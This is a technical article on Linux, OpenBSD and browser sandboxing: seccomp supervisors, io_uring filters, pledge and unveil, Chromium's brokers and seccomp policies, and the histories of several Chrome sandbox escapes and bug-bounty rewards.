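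The supervisor avoids this race by opening the font itself, using its own copy of the name. It then has the kernel place the resulting file descriptor in the viewer and complete the suspended call in the same step. The viewer's "openat" returns as if it had opened the file itself. If another thread has changed the name in the meantime, the change has no effect because the kernel never reads it. Brokers, the helper processes in browser sandboxes, work on the same principle.

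The supervisor can still open the wrong file. Links and renamed directories can cause this, as they did in Janus, and the supervisor may have a different working directory or view of the file tree from the viewer. Some names also depend on which process looks them up. For example, "/proc/self" refers to the supervisor, not the viewer, when the supervisor opens it. A mistake can be worse than in Janus, because the supervisor may have access to files that the viewer couldn't open itself. It's safer for the supervisor to open the file and check what the descriptor refers to before passing it to the viewer. "openat2" also has options that keep a lookup inside a chosen directory.

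A signal to the waiting program can abort its request while the supervisor is partway through a long job, such as mounting a filesystem. One option makes the program ignore non-fatal signals once the supervisor has received the request. Another option restarts a call that a signal interrupted before that point. The signal handler may have changed the program's memory by then, so the supervisor has to check the restarted call from the beginning.

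### Operations queued through io_uring

Landlock and user notification help with calls whose arguments a filter can't read, but the filter doesn't receive operations requested through io_uring at all. This interface, added to Linux in 2019, lets a program request many operations without making a system call for each. The program calls "io_uring_setup" to create a ring, a pair of queues in memory shared with the kernel. It writes requests into one queue, for example to open a file, create a socket or read data. A single call to "io_uring_enter" can submit the whole batch, and the kernel puts the results in the other queue. In one mode, a kernel thread watches the request queue, so the program can submit requests without that call.

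A seccomp filter checks calls to "io_uring_setup" and "io_uring_enter" but not the requests in the io_uring queue. If a filter refuses "openat" but permits these two calls, the program can still open files through io_uring. Any blocklist written before 2019 has this gap, while an allowlist has it only if it includes the two calls.

Io_uring also added a large amount of new kernel code for attackers to target. Google pays researchers for working attacks on the Linux kernel. *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) reported that 60% of the past year's submissions exploited io_uring. Google had paid about $1 million for these, out of $1.8 million since the programme began. Every submission that got past Google's experimental protections used an io_uring flaw.

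Researchers choose their own targets, and once one of them finds a weak component others are likely to look there too, so the 60% is not io_uring's share of all kernel flaws. It does show that skilled attackers found it worth their time. Koczka noted that the code was fairly new and still changing, and that its flaws gave attackers unusually useful footholds. Google considered io_uring safe only for trusted components, and in June 2023 it announced or described these restrictions:

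- ChromeOS disabled io_uring while its developers looked for ways to sandbox it.
- Android's seccomp filter kept apps from reaching it, and Google planned to limit it to a few system processes.
- Google's production servers ran with it disabled.
- For GKE Autopilot, a managed container service, Google was still investigating whether to disable it by default.

### Filters for queued operations in Linux 7.0

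In January 2026, Jens Axboe, the creator of io_uring, set out to close the gap with *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (Axboe, 2026). He acknowledged that software relying on system-call filters, such as Docker, could do little except disable io_uring entirely. The kernel could already restrict a ring, but only if the program created it disabled, chose the permitted operations and then enabled it. These restrictions allowed or blocked each operation regardless of its arguments, and a launcher couldn't impose them on a program in advance.

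Axboe's first proposal extended these simple restrictions to a whole task, the kernel's term for a thread or process. Later that month he added filters written in classic BPF, which he chose over eBPF because any user can install them, while containers often can't use eBPF. Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, submitted the work on February 6, and LWN lists it among the significant changes in Linux 7.0, released that April.

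Each filter applies to one kind of operation. The kernel takes a request from the queue, copies the options it needs into its own memory and then runs the filter on the copy. The program can no longer change these values, so the filter can safely check some data that seccomp can't. For example, it can check the flags of "openat2", which the program passes in a memory structure. The manual for liburing, the C library for io_uring, lists what a filter receives. According to the liburing manual's *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, the fields are:

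| Operation | Fields the filter can inspect |
|---|---|
| every operation | the operation's number, the request's flags and a label chosen by the program |
| creating a socket | also the network family, socket type and protocol |
| opening a file | also the open flags, the permissions for a new file and the options for looking up the path |

If a filter returns zero, the request fails with an access error; any other value permits it. To allow only IPv4 sockets, a filter needs four instructions: one loads the network family, one compares it with the number for IPv4, and the other two return 1 for a match or 0 otherwise.

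The table doesn't include file names or the destinations of network connections. An io_uring filter can let the viewer open files only for reading, but it can't limit the viewer to the fonts directory. Landlock can, because the kernel runs the same Landlock check whether a program opens a file through a ring or through an ordinary system call. The io_uring filters don't affect ordinary calls, so a sandbox that permits both routes also needs a seccomp filter with matching rules.

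Operations without a filter stay permitted unless the developer sets an option that refuses them, which makes the filters an allowlist. In Axboe's *[PATCH 1/7] io_uring* (2026), the option permanently refuses every operation that has no filter when the option is set. A filter added later can't lift the refusal, so the developer has to set the option with the last filter, after installing the filters for all other permitted operations. The kernel fills in the refusals from its own list of operations, so a newer kernel running the same program will also refuse operations that didn't exist when the developer wrote it.

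A process can install a filter on itself or on a single ring if it has no_new_privs set or broad administrative rights, as with seccomp. A filter on the process applies to every ring the process creates afterwards. Its children inherit the filter and can add stricter ones, but neither they nor the process can remove it. If several filters cover the same operation, all of them must permit it. Children don't inherit a filter on a single ring.

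A filter that a process installs on itself does not cover io_uring rings that already exist. If a server creates a ring at startup and then installs a filter that blocks requests to open files, an attacker who takes over the server can still submit those requests through the old ring. To prevent this, the developer has to install the filter before the server creates any ring, or put a separate filter on the old one.

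## OpenBSD's pledge and unveil

A Linux developer may need a seccomp filter, a Landlock ruleset and a set of io_uring filters to confine one document viewer. OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system whose developers prioritize security, has two system calls for this. A program uses pledge to declare which kinds of operations it will need from then on, and unveil to declare which files and directories it will use.

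### What the promises permit

A program passes pledge a string of keywords called promises, for example "stdio rpath". Each promise names a group of related operations, and the kernel refuses operations outside the groups in the string. OpenBSD's *pledge(2)*, the manual page for the call, describes about three dozen groups. Seven common promises are:

| Promise | What it permits |
|---|---|
| stdio | managing memory, reading and writing descriptors that are already open, and using pipes, timers and signals |
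| rpath | looking up paths, reading file information and opening files for reading |
| wpath | opening files for writing |
| cpath | creating and deleting files |
| inet | creating internet sockets, connecting to other machines and accepting connections |
| proc | creating child processes, sending signals to other processes and changing priorities |
| exec | replacing the running program with another through "execve" |

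The stdio promise alone covers 71 system calls, some of them with conditions. For example, "sendto" works only without a destination address, so a program can use it only on a connection it already has. An empty promise string allows only "_exit", which is enough for a program that just does a calculation in memory shared with another process.

The kernel keeps a table of the promises that permit each call. In OpenBSD's March 2026 patch to this table, the entry for "unlink", which deletes a file, contains only cpath. The kernel checks the table before running most of the call's code, so pledge reduces the kernel attack surface much as a seccomp filter does. Other checks happen later, inside kernel operations, and can use information that a seccomp filter never receives. For instance, the dns promise permits only sockets that the C library has marked for name lookups, which use port 53.

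If a program breaks a promise, the kernel usually kills it with SIGABRT, which the program can't catch, and saves a copy of its memory for the developer if possible. An OpenBSD developer's essay, *Privilege drop, privilege separation, and restricted-service operating mode in OpenBSD*, stresses that an attacker therefore doesn't get a second attempt. Developers can add the promise "error" to get an error code instead.

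### Dropping promises as the program runs

A program can call pledge again to give up promises, but it can't regain them. Most programs need broad access at startup and much less by the time they handle untrusted data. OpenBSD's "ping", which tests whether another machine answers, reads its command-line options before it calls pledge. It then pledges "stdio inet dns" if the user wants host names in the output, and only "stdio inet" otherwise.

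The "file" command, which identifies a file's type from its contents, splits itself into two processes and calls pledge four times:

| Stage | Promises |
|---|---|
| the whole program at the start | stdio rpath getpw recvfd sendfd id proc |
| the parent, after creating the child | stdio rpath sendfd |
| the child, while switching to a less privileged user | stdio getpw recvfd id |
| the child, while examining contents | stdio recvfd |

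The parent opens each file without reading it and uses sendfd to pass the descriptor to the child. The child examines the contents, which may be malicious, and reports the file's type. An attacker who takes over the child can't open a file or a network connection, and neither process can write to the disk.

Pledge also takes a second string, execpromises, which applies to any program the process later starts with "execve". A program that calls pledge with "stdio rpath proc exec" and "stdio rpath" can start other programs, but they begin with only the "stdio" and "rpath" promises. Without execpromises, the new program starts without pledge restrictions.

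The kernel also refuses to start a set-user-ID program under `execpromises`, for the same reason that Linux requires `no_new_privs`. An ordinary pledge ends at `execve`, so a process can't use it to attack a privileged program.

### Restricting paths with unveil

A program with rpath can open any file that its user may read. Bob Beck's *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD* gives Google's Chrome browser as an example. Pledge restricted Chrome's system calls, but Chrome could still read the user's SSH keys, and it couldn't hide them with chroot because that call requires administrator privileges. Beck and Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, created unveil to deal with this, and it first appeared in OpenBSD 6.4.

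The first call to unveil hides the entire filesystem except for one path, and later calls add more paths. With each path the program gives a string of permissions: "r" for reading, "w" for writing, "x" for executing and "c" for creating and deleting. A rule for a directory covers everything beneath it unless a more specific rule applies. According to OpenBSD's *unveil*, the manual page, the kernel returns one of two errors:

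- ENOENT, the usual error for a missing file, if no rule covers the path.
- EACCES, "permission denied", if a rule covers the path but doesn't allow the operation.

Neither error kills the process, so a hijacked program can keep guessing at paths, which it couldn't do after breaking a promise.

The kernel applies the rules while it looks up a path, so unveil, like Landlock, avoids the race that Janus faced. For a directory, the kernel records the directory itself, so if that directory is deleted and another is created with the same name, the program can't access the new one. For a single file, the kernel records the name within the directory, so the program can still use the file after it is deleted and recreated.

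Until a program locks its unveil rules, an attacker who takes it over can unveil more paths. A program locks the rules by calling unveil with two null arguments, or by calling pledge without the "unveil" promise. OpenBSD's dhcpleased, which obtains a network address automatically, uses the null arguments in its most privileged process. That process can't use pledge, because no promise covers opening and setting up a new packet-capture device. It unveils its configuration file, the device and its directory of saved addresses, and then locks the rules.

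### A program that prints checksums

Suppose a program reads every file directly inside /srv/photos and prints a checksum for each, so that the owner can later tell whether a file has changed. On OpenBSD its main function could be:

```c
int main(void)
{
    if (unveil("/srv/photos", "r") == -1)
        err(1, "unveil");
    if (pledge("stdio rpath", NULL) == -1)
        err(1, "pledge");

    print_checksums("/srv/photos");
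    return 0;
}
```

The program calls unveil and pledge before it opens any photo. If either call fails, "err" prints a message and stops the program, so it never continues unprotected. Unveil has to come first because the pledge string doesn't contain "unveil", which prevents any later changes to the unveil rules.

For each photo, the program opens the file under rpath, reads it under stdio and writes a line of output, also under stdio. Now suppose the code that reads the photos has a flaw, and a malicious file lets an attacker take control:

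| What the attacker tries | Result |
|---|---|
| read the user's private key | ENOENT, and the program continues |
| overwrite a photo | killed, no wpath |
| delete a photo | killed, no cpath |
| change a photo's permissions | killed, no fattr |
| connect to a server | killed, no inet |
| start a shell | killed, no exec |
| print false checksums | succeeds |
| copy a photo's contents to the output | succeeds |

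The last two matter if something else uses the output. A script that compares checksums would accept the false ones, and if the user had piped the output to a program that sends it over the network, the photos would leave the machine. As under a seccomp filter, the attacker also keeps any inherited descriptors and can look for flaws in the kernel code that stdio and rpath leave reachable.

### The same program under seccomp

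On 64-bit Linux, the program could install a seccomp filter at the same point. With the GNU C library, the allowlist would look roughly like this:

| Task | System calls on the Linux list | OpenBSD promise |
|---|---|---|
| open the directory and the photos | openat, with its flags checked | rpath |
| get a file's type and size | fstat, newfstatat | stdio, rpath |
| list the directory | getdents64 | rpath |
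| read and close files | read, lseek, close | stdio |
| print the checksums | write | stdio |
| manage memory | brk, mmap, munmap, getrandom | stdio |
| finish | exit_group | any |

The filter has to check the flags of "openat" because the same call can create a file or empty an existing one. The list includes two calls for file information because different versions of the library use different ones. If the developer built the program with musl, a smaller C library, the kernel would block its first line of output, since musl prints through "writev". Even a correct filter can't restrict the program's file access to /srv/photos, so the program also needs a Landlock ruleset.

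Although the list of 13 calls is longer and takes more work to maintain, it exposes less kernel code than the OpenBSD version does. The checksum program never creates a pipe or sets a timer, but its pledge permits both.

Justine (2022) ported pledge to Linux as a command that runs another program under a chosen set of promises. For example, it can run "ls" with the promises "stdio rpath" and only one directory visible. Network programs were harder to sandbox, partly because C libraries look up host names in different ways.

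### From tame to pledge

Pledge grew out of an unsuccessful attempt to use systrace. In 2015 Nicholas Marriott wrote a new version of "file" with separate parent and child processes and confined the child with systrace. Until then, the remote-login server "sshd" had been the only program in OpenBSD's base system to use it. The sandbox for "file" took 300 lines of code, according to OpenBSD's slides from that year, and lasted about six months. The developer's essay attributes the trouble partly to the fact that systrace worked at the level of system calls. Programmers call C library functions and often don't know which system calls those functions make.

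In July 2015 de Raadt proposed a simpler call named tame and rejected the alternatives. According to patrick_g's *Tame et OpenBSD* (2015), he objected to Capsicum, a sandboxing system from FreeBSD, because programs had to be deeply rewritten to use it. He also called it "insane" that BPF filters required developers to "write a program to observe your program", as quoted in *Pledge*, a page from isopenbsdsecu.re's critical review of OpenBSD's security features.

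The complaint is fair for hand-written filters, because the developer has to maintain a second program in another instruction set and update it whenever the first program's system calls change. Libseccomp generates the instructions, but the developer still has to choose the calls. De Raadt moved the lists of calls into the kernel, so the C library's maintainers can update them for every program at once.

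De Raadt and a few others tried the call, then named tame, on about 50 programs before adding it to OpenBSD's source code. The project left it disabled in version 5.8 and shipped it as pledge in 5.9. By then, according to OpenBSD's release announcement, developers had adapted 453 of the 707 programs in the base system (64%), but only 14 ports, which are separately maintained packages of outside software. Unveil spread more slowly, and a list of programs using it in OpenBSD's 2019 slides has more than 60 entries.

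An OpenBSD developer argued on the blog flak that the effort to pledge everything proved the idea could work beyond the first few programs. The figures are good evidence that pledge is easy to add, but they don't measure how many attacks it stops. In *It's a bird, it's a plane, it's* (2015), apenwarr questioned that benefit from the start. He saw little in tame that seccomp couldn't do, liked that ordinary programmers could understand it, and wondered how much making a program "less exploitable" was worth. He recalled that the designer of the qmail mail server had split it among several user accounts and later judged that this had done nothing for its security. Qmail is an unusual case, though, because it had very few serious flaws for the separation to contain.

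### Changing the whole system at once

OpenBSD's developers maintain the kernel, the C library and the base programs together and release them as one system. If a program opens a resource late, they can move that step to the start so that the program can give up the access before it reads untrusted data. They can also remove features that prevent tighter restrictions. On October 7, 2026, OpenBSD published fixes for numerous bugs in "isakmpd", which negotiates encryption keys for private networks. The developers deleted some of its debugging and logging features so that pledge and unveil could limit the damage from undiscovered bugs.

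OpenBSD's developers can also withdraw a promise. In March 2026 de Raadt removed "tmppath", which let programs use temporary files without giving them access to the rest of the filesystem. He wrote in the accompanying message, OpenBSD (2026), that developers had stopped using it in the base system within two weeks and had also fixed 18 ports. Any program that still requests it gets an error. Linux's developers could hardly do the same, because they try not to break existing programs and don't control the C libraries or most of the applications.

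Software developed outside the project is harder to sandbox on OpenBSD as well. A long-running program usually has to be split into separate processes before it can run with tight promises, and OpenBSD would have to maintain those changes for every new version. Firefox has used pledge by default on OpenBSD since May 2018 and unveil since December 2019, and Mozilla accepted the changes into the main source code. In 2022, Landry Breuil, who worked on the changes, still described Firefox's promises as "somewhat wide" and blamed a codebase not designed for sandboxing.

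### Coarse groups against individual calls

isopenbsdsecu.re searched OpenBSD's source in December 2019 for pledge calls that combined internet access with permission to write or create files. The search found 29, including calls in the FTP client and the "openssl" command. An attacker who took over such a program might be able to read private files and send them away.

The search overstates the problem somewhat. It excluded only lines containing the word "unveil", so it still counted programs that restrict their file access in a separate call. The mail filter "spamd", for example, appears in the results even though it is on the 2019 list of programs that use unveil. An FTP client also has to connect to servers and save files, so a list of individual calls would permit much the same operations. The bigger gap is in the network rules, since a program with inet can connect to any address and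 neither pledge nor unveil can limit it to one server.

OpenBSD's developers deliberately keep the groups broad. As a rule of thumb, they add a new promise only if at least two programs need it. Before adding a system call to an existing promise, they consider what it would let every program already using that promise do, and how much more of the kernel it would expose. Hundreds of programs depend on stdio, so a careless addition to it would weaken the restrictions on all of them.

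SerenityOS, an independent operating system, had its own versions of pledge and unveil by January 2020, and its promises are grouped differently. It has a separate promise for creating threads, which OpenBSD includes in "stdio". Another promise, "accept", lets a server receive connections on a socket it has already opened without letting it create new sockets. SerenityOS's "cat" begins by pledging "stdio rpath", the same two promises as the checksum program.

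### Voluntary use and programs started afterwards

Pledge has no effect on a program that never calls it, and malware writers have no reason to add the call. OpenBSD's developers intended it for legitimate programs that have bugs, and they put the call inside the program because only the program's own code can mark the point where startup ends. An outside policy has to permit everything the program needs during startup for as long as it runs. Administrators can at least check each process's use of pledge and unveil with an option that Klemens Nanni added to the process monitor "top" in November 2026, as OpenBSD Journal reported.

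The rules for "execve" leave a larger gap. If an attacker takes over a program that has the exec promise but has not set execpromises, the attacker can start a shell without any pledge. The shell also starts without unveil rules, even if the program had set execpromises. A seccomp filter or a Landlock ruleset would still apply to the shell.

According to the unveil manual, the call protects programs whose developers planned for it, and hiding files from arbitrary programs is dangerous. A program that unexpectedly loses access to a configuration file may behave badly. Many programs never need exec, and those that do can use unveil's "x" permission to limit which programs they start. This helps little if the allowed programs include a shell. A post on flak points out that a shell must be able to run programs and change files, but can at least give up network calls.

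Execpromises lets a process set pledge restrictions for the program it runs through `execve`. In 2018, Beck described it as not easy to use and wanted to combine it with unveil. He hoped there would eventually be a command that could run any program under chosen promises and paths, but OpenBSD still drops unveil rules at `execve`.

### File exceptions and `__pledge_open`

Some C library functions need system files even in programs that shouldn't open files. To print the local time, for example, the library reads time-zone data. Requiring rpath for this would give the program far more access than it needs, so OpenBSD's kernel made exceptions. A program with stdio could read the time-zone files, one with dns could read the list of known hosts, and one with getpw could read the user and group databases. But the kernel didn't check whether the request came from the library or the program's own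 code.

SerenityOS's developers avoided such exceptions because they found it strange for a kernel to assume where files are. The exceptions also caused security problems. On March 4, 2026, after a report from David Leadbeater, OpenBSD issued a fix that stopped paths containing ".." from leading out of the time-zone directory. The fix also stopped the kernel from simplifying paths before comparing them with the exceptions. De Raadt said this simplification had caused something like a check-to-use race.

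OpenBSD 7.9, released on May 19, 2026, moved the exceptions into a new system call, `__pledge_open`, meant only for the C library. A program without `rpath` can no longer open these files through an ordinary `open`. According to the 7.9 changelog, the kernel also prevents a program from using a descriptor returned by `__pledge_open` to change a file's permissions or truncate it, and from passing that descriptor to another process.

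The new call deliberately bypasses both pledge and unveil, which made it an obvious target. *A quick look at __pledge_open(2)* (2026) describes a test from that April. A program that could see only /home jumped to the point inside a library function where the function makes the new call, and asked for a file in /tmp. The program reached the call, but the kernel checked the path against its own fixed list and refused. Kernels built with an option for small installation systems skip this check and accept the library's paths. Attempts to compile a current kernel with that option failed, so the attack remains untested there.

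Alfredo Ortega found another way around the restrictions, also described on isopenbsdsecu.re. An attacker with administrator rights could place symbolic links in the time-zone directory and then read the files they pointed to. De Raadt's March change relied on administrators not putting such links there, but an attacker who can create them already has extensive control of the machine.

The April test also suggests that a hijacked program can still read the files on the kernel's list by jumping into the library, if it has the matching promise. Most of these files contain time zones, host names, and user and group names. The kernel always blocks attempts to open the password hash database.

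## Browser sandboxes and their helper processes

A web browser needs the user's files, the network and the graphics hardware, so an allowlist that permits every system call the whole program needs confines it very little. The designers of Janus met this problem when they hoped to confine entire browsers. Chrome's developers avoided it by splitting the browser into several processes, each with its own restrictions. According to the Chromium Blog (2008), Chrome launched with its sandbox enabled on all the platforms it then supported.

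The tightest restrictions apply to the renderer, the process that interprets a page's HTML and runs its JavaScript. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes renderers as "likely to be compromised", since they process untrusted input. Chromium's developers don't expect to find every bug before attackers do, and the project's sandbox design document calls it nearly impossible to reason about the combined behavior of so large a codebase. The sandbox is meant to give hard guarantees about what a piece of code can do, whatever its input.

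A renderer gets most of what it needs by sending messages to the browser process, which acts as a broker. This is the main process, and it draws the address bar and menus. It runs without a sandbox, according to Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows*. Separate processes handle graphics, network traffic, audio and other jobs.

### Saving a file from a web page

Suppose the user writes a note in a web-based text editor and clicks "Save as". In Chrome, this happens:

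1. The page's script requests a save dialog. The renderer can't open files by name, so it sends the request to the browser process.
2. The browser process checks that the user has recently clicked or typed in the page. An intact renderer has already checked this, but a hijacked one can skip the check, so the browser process repeats it.
3. The browser process shows the dialog, and the user chooses "notes.txt" in the documents folder. It would refuse some sensitive locations, such as the folder that holds the user's SSH keys.
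4. The browser process creates an object tied to that one file and sends the renderer a reference to it. The page learns the file's name but not where the folder is.
5. The renderer sends the text using this reference. The browser process writes it to a temporary file, and once the page has finished, it runs safety checks and moves the result to "notes.txt".

An attacker who controls the renderer can fill "notes.txt" with rubbish. But the messages in the last two steps contain no path, so the attacker can't redirect the text to another file.

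Some web apps keep a database in their site's private storage, and sending every write through the browser process would be slow. The browser process can instead open the database file and pass the descriptor to the renderer, much as a seccomp supervisor can open a font for a document viewer. Chromium's system-call policy for renderers permits "pwrite64", "ftruncate" and "fsync", which write to a file, change its length and force its data onto the disk, but only if the file is already open.

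### The first layer on Linux

Chromium's Linux sandbox has two layers, which correspond to the two purposes of filtering. The first, which its developers call the "semantics" layer, cuts the process off from most resources. The second reduces the kernel attack surface.

Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* describes the older form of the first layer. A small set-user-ID program starts with administrator privileges and puts the future renderer into new process and network namespaces. A helper that shares the renderer's view of the filesystem then calls chroot, which leaves both in an empty, read-only directory. Finally, the program gives up its capabilities and returns to the user's identity. On modern kernels, Chromium uses user namespaces instead of the set-user-ID program.

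A seccomp filter alone would not fully isolate a renderer, because the browser's processes run under different filters and the renderer might take control of a process with a looser one. Refusing "ptrace" blocks the obvious route, but others are harder to spot, such as opening one of the files in "/proc" through which Linux exposes other processes. A renderer in its own process namespace can't find those processes. According to Chromium's overview, the first layer can also restrict network access, which is difficult with a filter.

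### The second layer and its argument checks

Chromium's seccomp filters start from a shared baseline policy, and each type of process adds its own exceptions. The baseline is an allowlist, so a call it has no rule for crashes the process. For many familiar calls, however, the filter returns an error code and lets the program continue. A library that tries to open a settings file gets "operation not permitted" and can often work without the file.

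Chromium's baseline also checks arguments wherever they are plain numbers:

- "clone" can start a thread but not a new process.
- "madvise", which tells the kernel how a program plans to use its memory, accepts only five kinds of advice.
- "kill" can send signals only to the process itself.
- "socketpair", which creates two connected sockets, works only for local communication.

The baseline policy can't check the options passed to `clone3` because they are stored in memory that the filter can't read. It therefore returns `ENOSYS`, the error for a system call that doesn't exist, and the C library falls back to `clone`. This works only while C libraries support kernels without `clone3`.

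Each policy needs a separate check for "ioctl". This call sends device-specific commands, so a single call number leads to code in hundreds of drivers. Chromium's desktop renderer policy permits three commands, which read terminal settings, return the number of bytes waiting to be read, and synchronize access to a shared graphics buffer. Any other command crashes the renderer.

The graphics (GPU) and network processes need much more:

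| Operation | Renderer | GPU process | Network process, if sandboxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| open a file by name | refused | through a broker | through a broker |
| "ioctl" commands | three | all | a short list, mostly queries about network interfaces |
| create a network socket | refused | refused | TCP and UDP only |
| change memory protection | with restricted flags | with any flags | with restricted flags |

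Most of the entries in the GPU column are there because of graphics drivers. Part of a driver runs inside the GPU process as a library written by the hardware's manufacturer, and it uses commands and memory flags that Chromium's developers can't predict. According to comments in Chromium's GPU policy, every form of "mmap" is permitted because of Nvidia's driver. Chromium's code for choosing policies also applies the GPU policy, with one more memory call allowed, to the process that runs AI models on the user's machine.

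The GPU process has its own file broker, a helper that starts before the sandbox is in place, according to Chromium's source. When a driver calls "openat", the filter returns TRAP, and Chromium's signal handler packs the request into a message. The broker compares the path with a list of permitted files. If the path is on the list, the broker opens the file and sends back the descriptor. The handler returns the descriptor to the driver as the result of the call, so the driver needs no changes.

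Chromium's network policy lists the individual socket options it permits but allows "connect" to any address, which a browser needs. On Linux, the policy is usually inactive. In a November 2025 copy of Chromium's settings, the sandbox for the network process is off by default on Linux, on by default on Windows, and always on in macOS.

Chromium also tests its filters at startup. In a renderer, it tries to change the permissions of file descriptor −1, which is never valid. The filter should make this call fail with "operation not permitted" instead of the kernel's usual "bad file descriptor" error, and Chromium ends the process if it gets any other result. This test catches a filter that failed to load, but it can't show that the allowlist is correct.

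Chromium doesn't yet use Landlock on desktop Linux, although its developers have written that they would like to. Landlock could benefit the GPU process by letting the kernel enforce the list of files that the broker now checks.

### Windows, macOS and Firefox

Windows has no general equivalent of seccomp, so Chromium relies mainly on the system's access checks. Every process has a token that records its user, groups and privileges. Windows compares the token with the permissions on a file, pipe or other object before it grants access. Chromium gives renderers a token with almost no rights, and Chromium's design document calls it "near impossible" to find an existing object that such a process could open. The browser process therefore opens nearly everything a renderer needs and copies the handles, the Windows counterpart of file descriptors, into the renderer. The token doesn't protect anything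 that has no permissions to check, such as files on a FAT-formatted memory stick.

The token also does little to shrink the kernel attack surface, so Chromium uses win32k lockdown. Win32k is the part of the Windows kernel that manages windows and drawing, and attackers have found many flaws in it. Since Windows 8, a process can permanently give up all calls to win32k. This is far cruder than a seccomp filter, since it blocks hundreds of calls together and leaves the rest of the kernel's calls available. It suits a renderer because other processes can do the drawing. Two system libraries normally call win32k when they load, so Chromium fakes their startup, according to comments in its settings.

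On macOS, Chromium uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. A Seatbelt profile is a text file of rules about operations, such as reading files under a certain path or contacting a named system service. Chromium's profiles deny everything by default and then list what each type of process needs. As with Landlock, the kernel applies the rules while it carries out an operation, so a profile can safely refer to file names. macOS system services run as separate processes that programs contact by message, so each service on the list acts as another broker, maintained by Apple rather than Google.

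Firefox borrows heavily from Chromium's sandboxing code. On Windows it uses Chromium's sandbox library and win32k lockdown, and on Linux it has its own seccomp policies, written with Chromium's tools for building filters, according to comments and other source files indexed by Searchfox. Firefox has been slower than Chromium to separate its graphics code. Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), from Mozilla's security blog, announced that Firefox would get a separate, sandboxed GPU process on all operating systems during 2026. From then on, Mozilla would pay its sandbox-escape reward only for taking over the parent process, Firefox's equivalent of the browser process.

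### Every removed call returns as a message

A sandboxed renderer can't make the system calls needed to save files, play sound or fetch data, so it sends messages to more privileged processes that do these jobs for the page. If an attacker controls the renderer, they can exploit a flaw in the code that handles these messages without making a forbidden system call. The filter allows the renderer to write to the message channel and can't read what it sends.

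Code that receives messages from a sandboxed process must treat their contents as hostile. On Windows, Chromium intercepts some system functions inside the sandboxed process and forwards them to the broker. The intercepting code first checks whether the policy permits the request, but Chromium's design document describes this check as a speed optimization, not a security guarantee. Security depends on the broker's own check, because a hijacked process can bypass code in its own memory.

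The broker also has to identify which process sent each message. Chrome normally puts different sites in different renderers, and a renderer hijacked through one site shouldn't receive the user's cookies for another. The browser process keeps its own record of which site each renderer handles and checks requests against it. It kills any renderer that sends a message an intact renderer would never send.

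### Six bugs in one chain

In March 2012, Google ran a contest called Pwnium for attacks on Chrome. A researcher known as Pinkie Pie won a prize with a chain of six bugs. Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012), by two Chrome engineers, explains it after the fixes:

| Bug | Mistake in Chrome | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a page that Chrome had loaded in advance could start a type of plug-in meant only for installed extensions and apps | code in a very tight sandbox, but with a direct line to the GPU process |
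| 2 | the GPU process miscalculated the size of a buffer | control of the GPU process |
| 3 | the GPU process could briefly connect to a new renderer's message channel before the renderer did | the ability to impersonate a renderer |
| 4 | an ordinary renderer could open the extension manager, a page with special privileges | a privileged renderer to impersonate |
| 5 | the extension manager's renderer could choose where to load an extension from | an extension of the attacker's choice |
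| 6 | Chrome didn't ask the user to confirm an extension with an old kind of plug-in | code outside the sandbox, with all of the user's privileges |

Only the second bug was a memory error. The others were missing or badly timed checks, and none of the six was in the operating system's kernel. The GPU process's weaker sandbox let it list and connect to the channels that Chrome's processes use for messages, and without that access the third step would have failed.

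The attack needed all six bugs, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. Within 24 hours, Chrome's developers blocked this chain and another winning entry, by Sergey Glazunov, which used roughly ten bugs.

A short chain of bugs can be enough to escape the sandbox. In October 2012, Pinkie Pie won a second contest and its $60,000 prize with two bugs, according to Chromium Blog's *Pwnium 2* (2012). One let him take over the renderer through its code for vector graphics, and the other was in the layer that carries messages between processes. A flaw in that layer is especially valuable to an attacker because every sandboxed process has to use it.

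### Broker flaws in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still find flaws in the message layer. In April 2025, a researcher using the name Micky reported a way to escape Chrome's sandbox through Mojo, its current message layer. Google fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-4609, in mid-May and paid the researcher $250,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*. Google's public description attributes the flaw to an incorrect handle. On Windows, a handle carries its access rights, so a single reply from the broker containing the wrong handle can give a sandboxed process access that its restricted token would deny.

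Criminals and spies also exploit such mistakes. Gough's *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)* describes two logic bugs that let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox on Windows. In a logic bug, the code does what the programmers wrote, but they overlooked a case. Gough, who works on Chrome's defenses, expects logic bugs to remain after developers have eliminated memory errors. Rewriting a broker in a memory-safe language would prevent the second bug in Pinkie Pie's chain but probably none of the other five.

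In August 2026, the security company XBOW escaped Chrome's sandbox through Crashpad, the helper that collects crash reports. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes a chain of three bugs: one in the JavaScript compiler, one in the decoder for animated WebP images, and a memory error in Crashpad. Crash reporting is a risky job for a broker because it has to examine a process that has just failed, possibly because an attacker was tampering with it, and needs enough privilege to read that process's memory. Google has fixed all three bugs, according to *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026).

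### What an escape costs and earns

XBOW built its chain in six days using AI agents that ran parallel searches, each with a narrow goal. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months for a full chain. XBOW's first submission had taken two months. Experience with that first chain may explain some of the later speedup, but a drop from months to days is still significant. Layers protect users partly by making attacks slow and expensive, and AI is making attacks faster and cheaper. Defenders can use the same tools to find the bugs first.

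Google pays up to $250,000 for a full exploit chain that ends in the browser process, and XBOW received the first such reward under rules introduced in April 2026. TechRadar reported that the attack must work on the latest operating systems and hardware. Google offers a further $250,128 for defeating MiraclePtr, a protection against code that uses memory after releasing it.

Rewards for single bugs are far lower, and they changed twice in 2026. Google first cut them as AI tools produced a surge of reports, according to SecurityWeek, and then raised some of them in October. Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, gives the new amounts:

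| What the researcher reports | Reward |
|---|---|
| a basic memory-corruption bug | $2,000 |
| a controlled read or crash in the browser, GPU or network process | $4,000 |
| a write or a use of released memory in the renderer | up to $8,000 |
| a controlled write | up to $20,000 |

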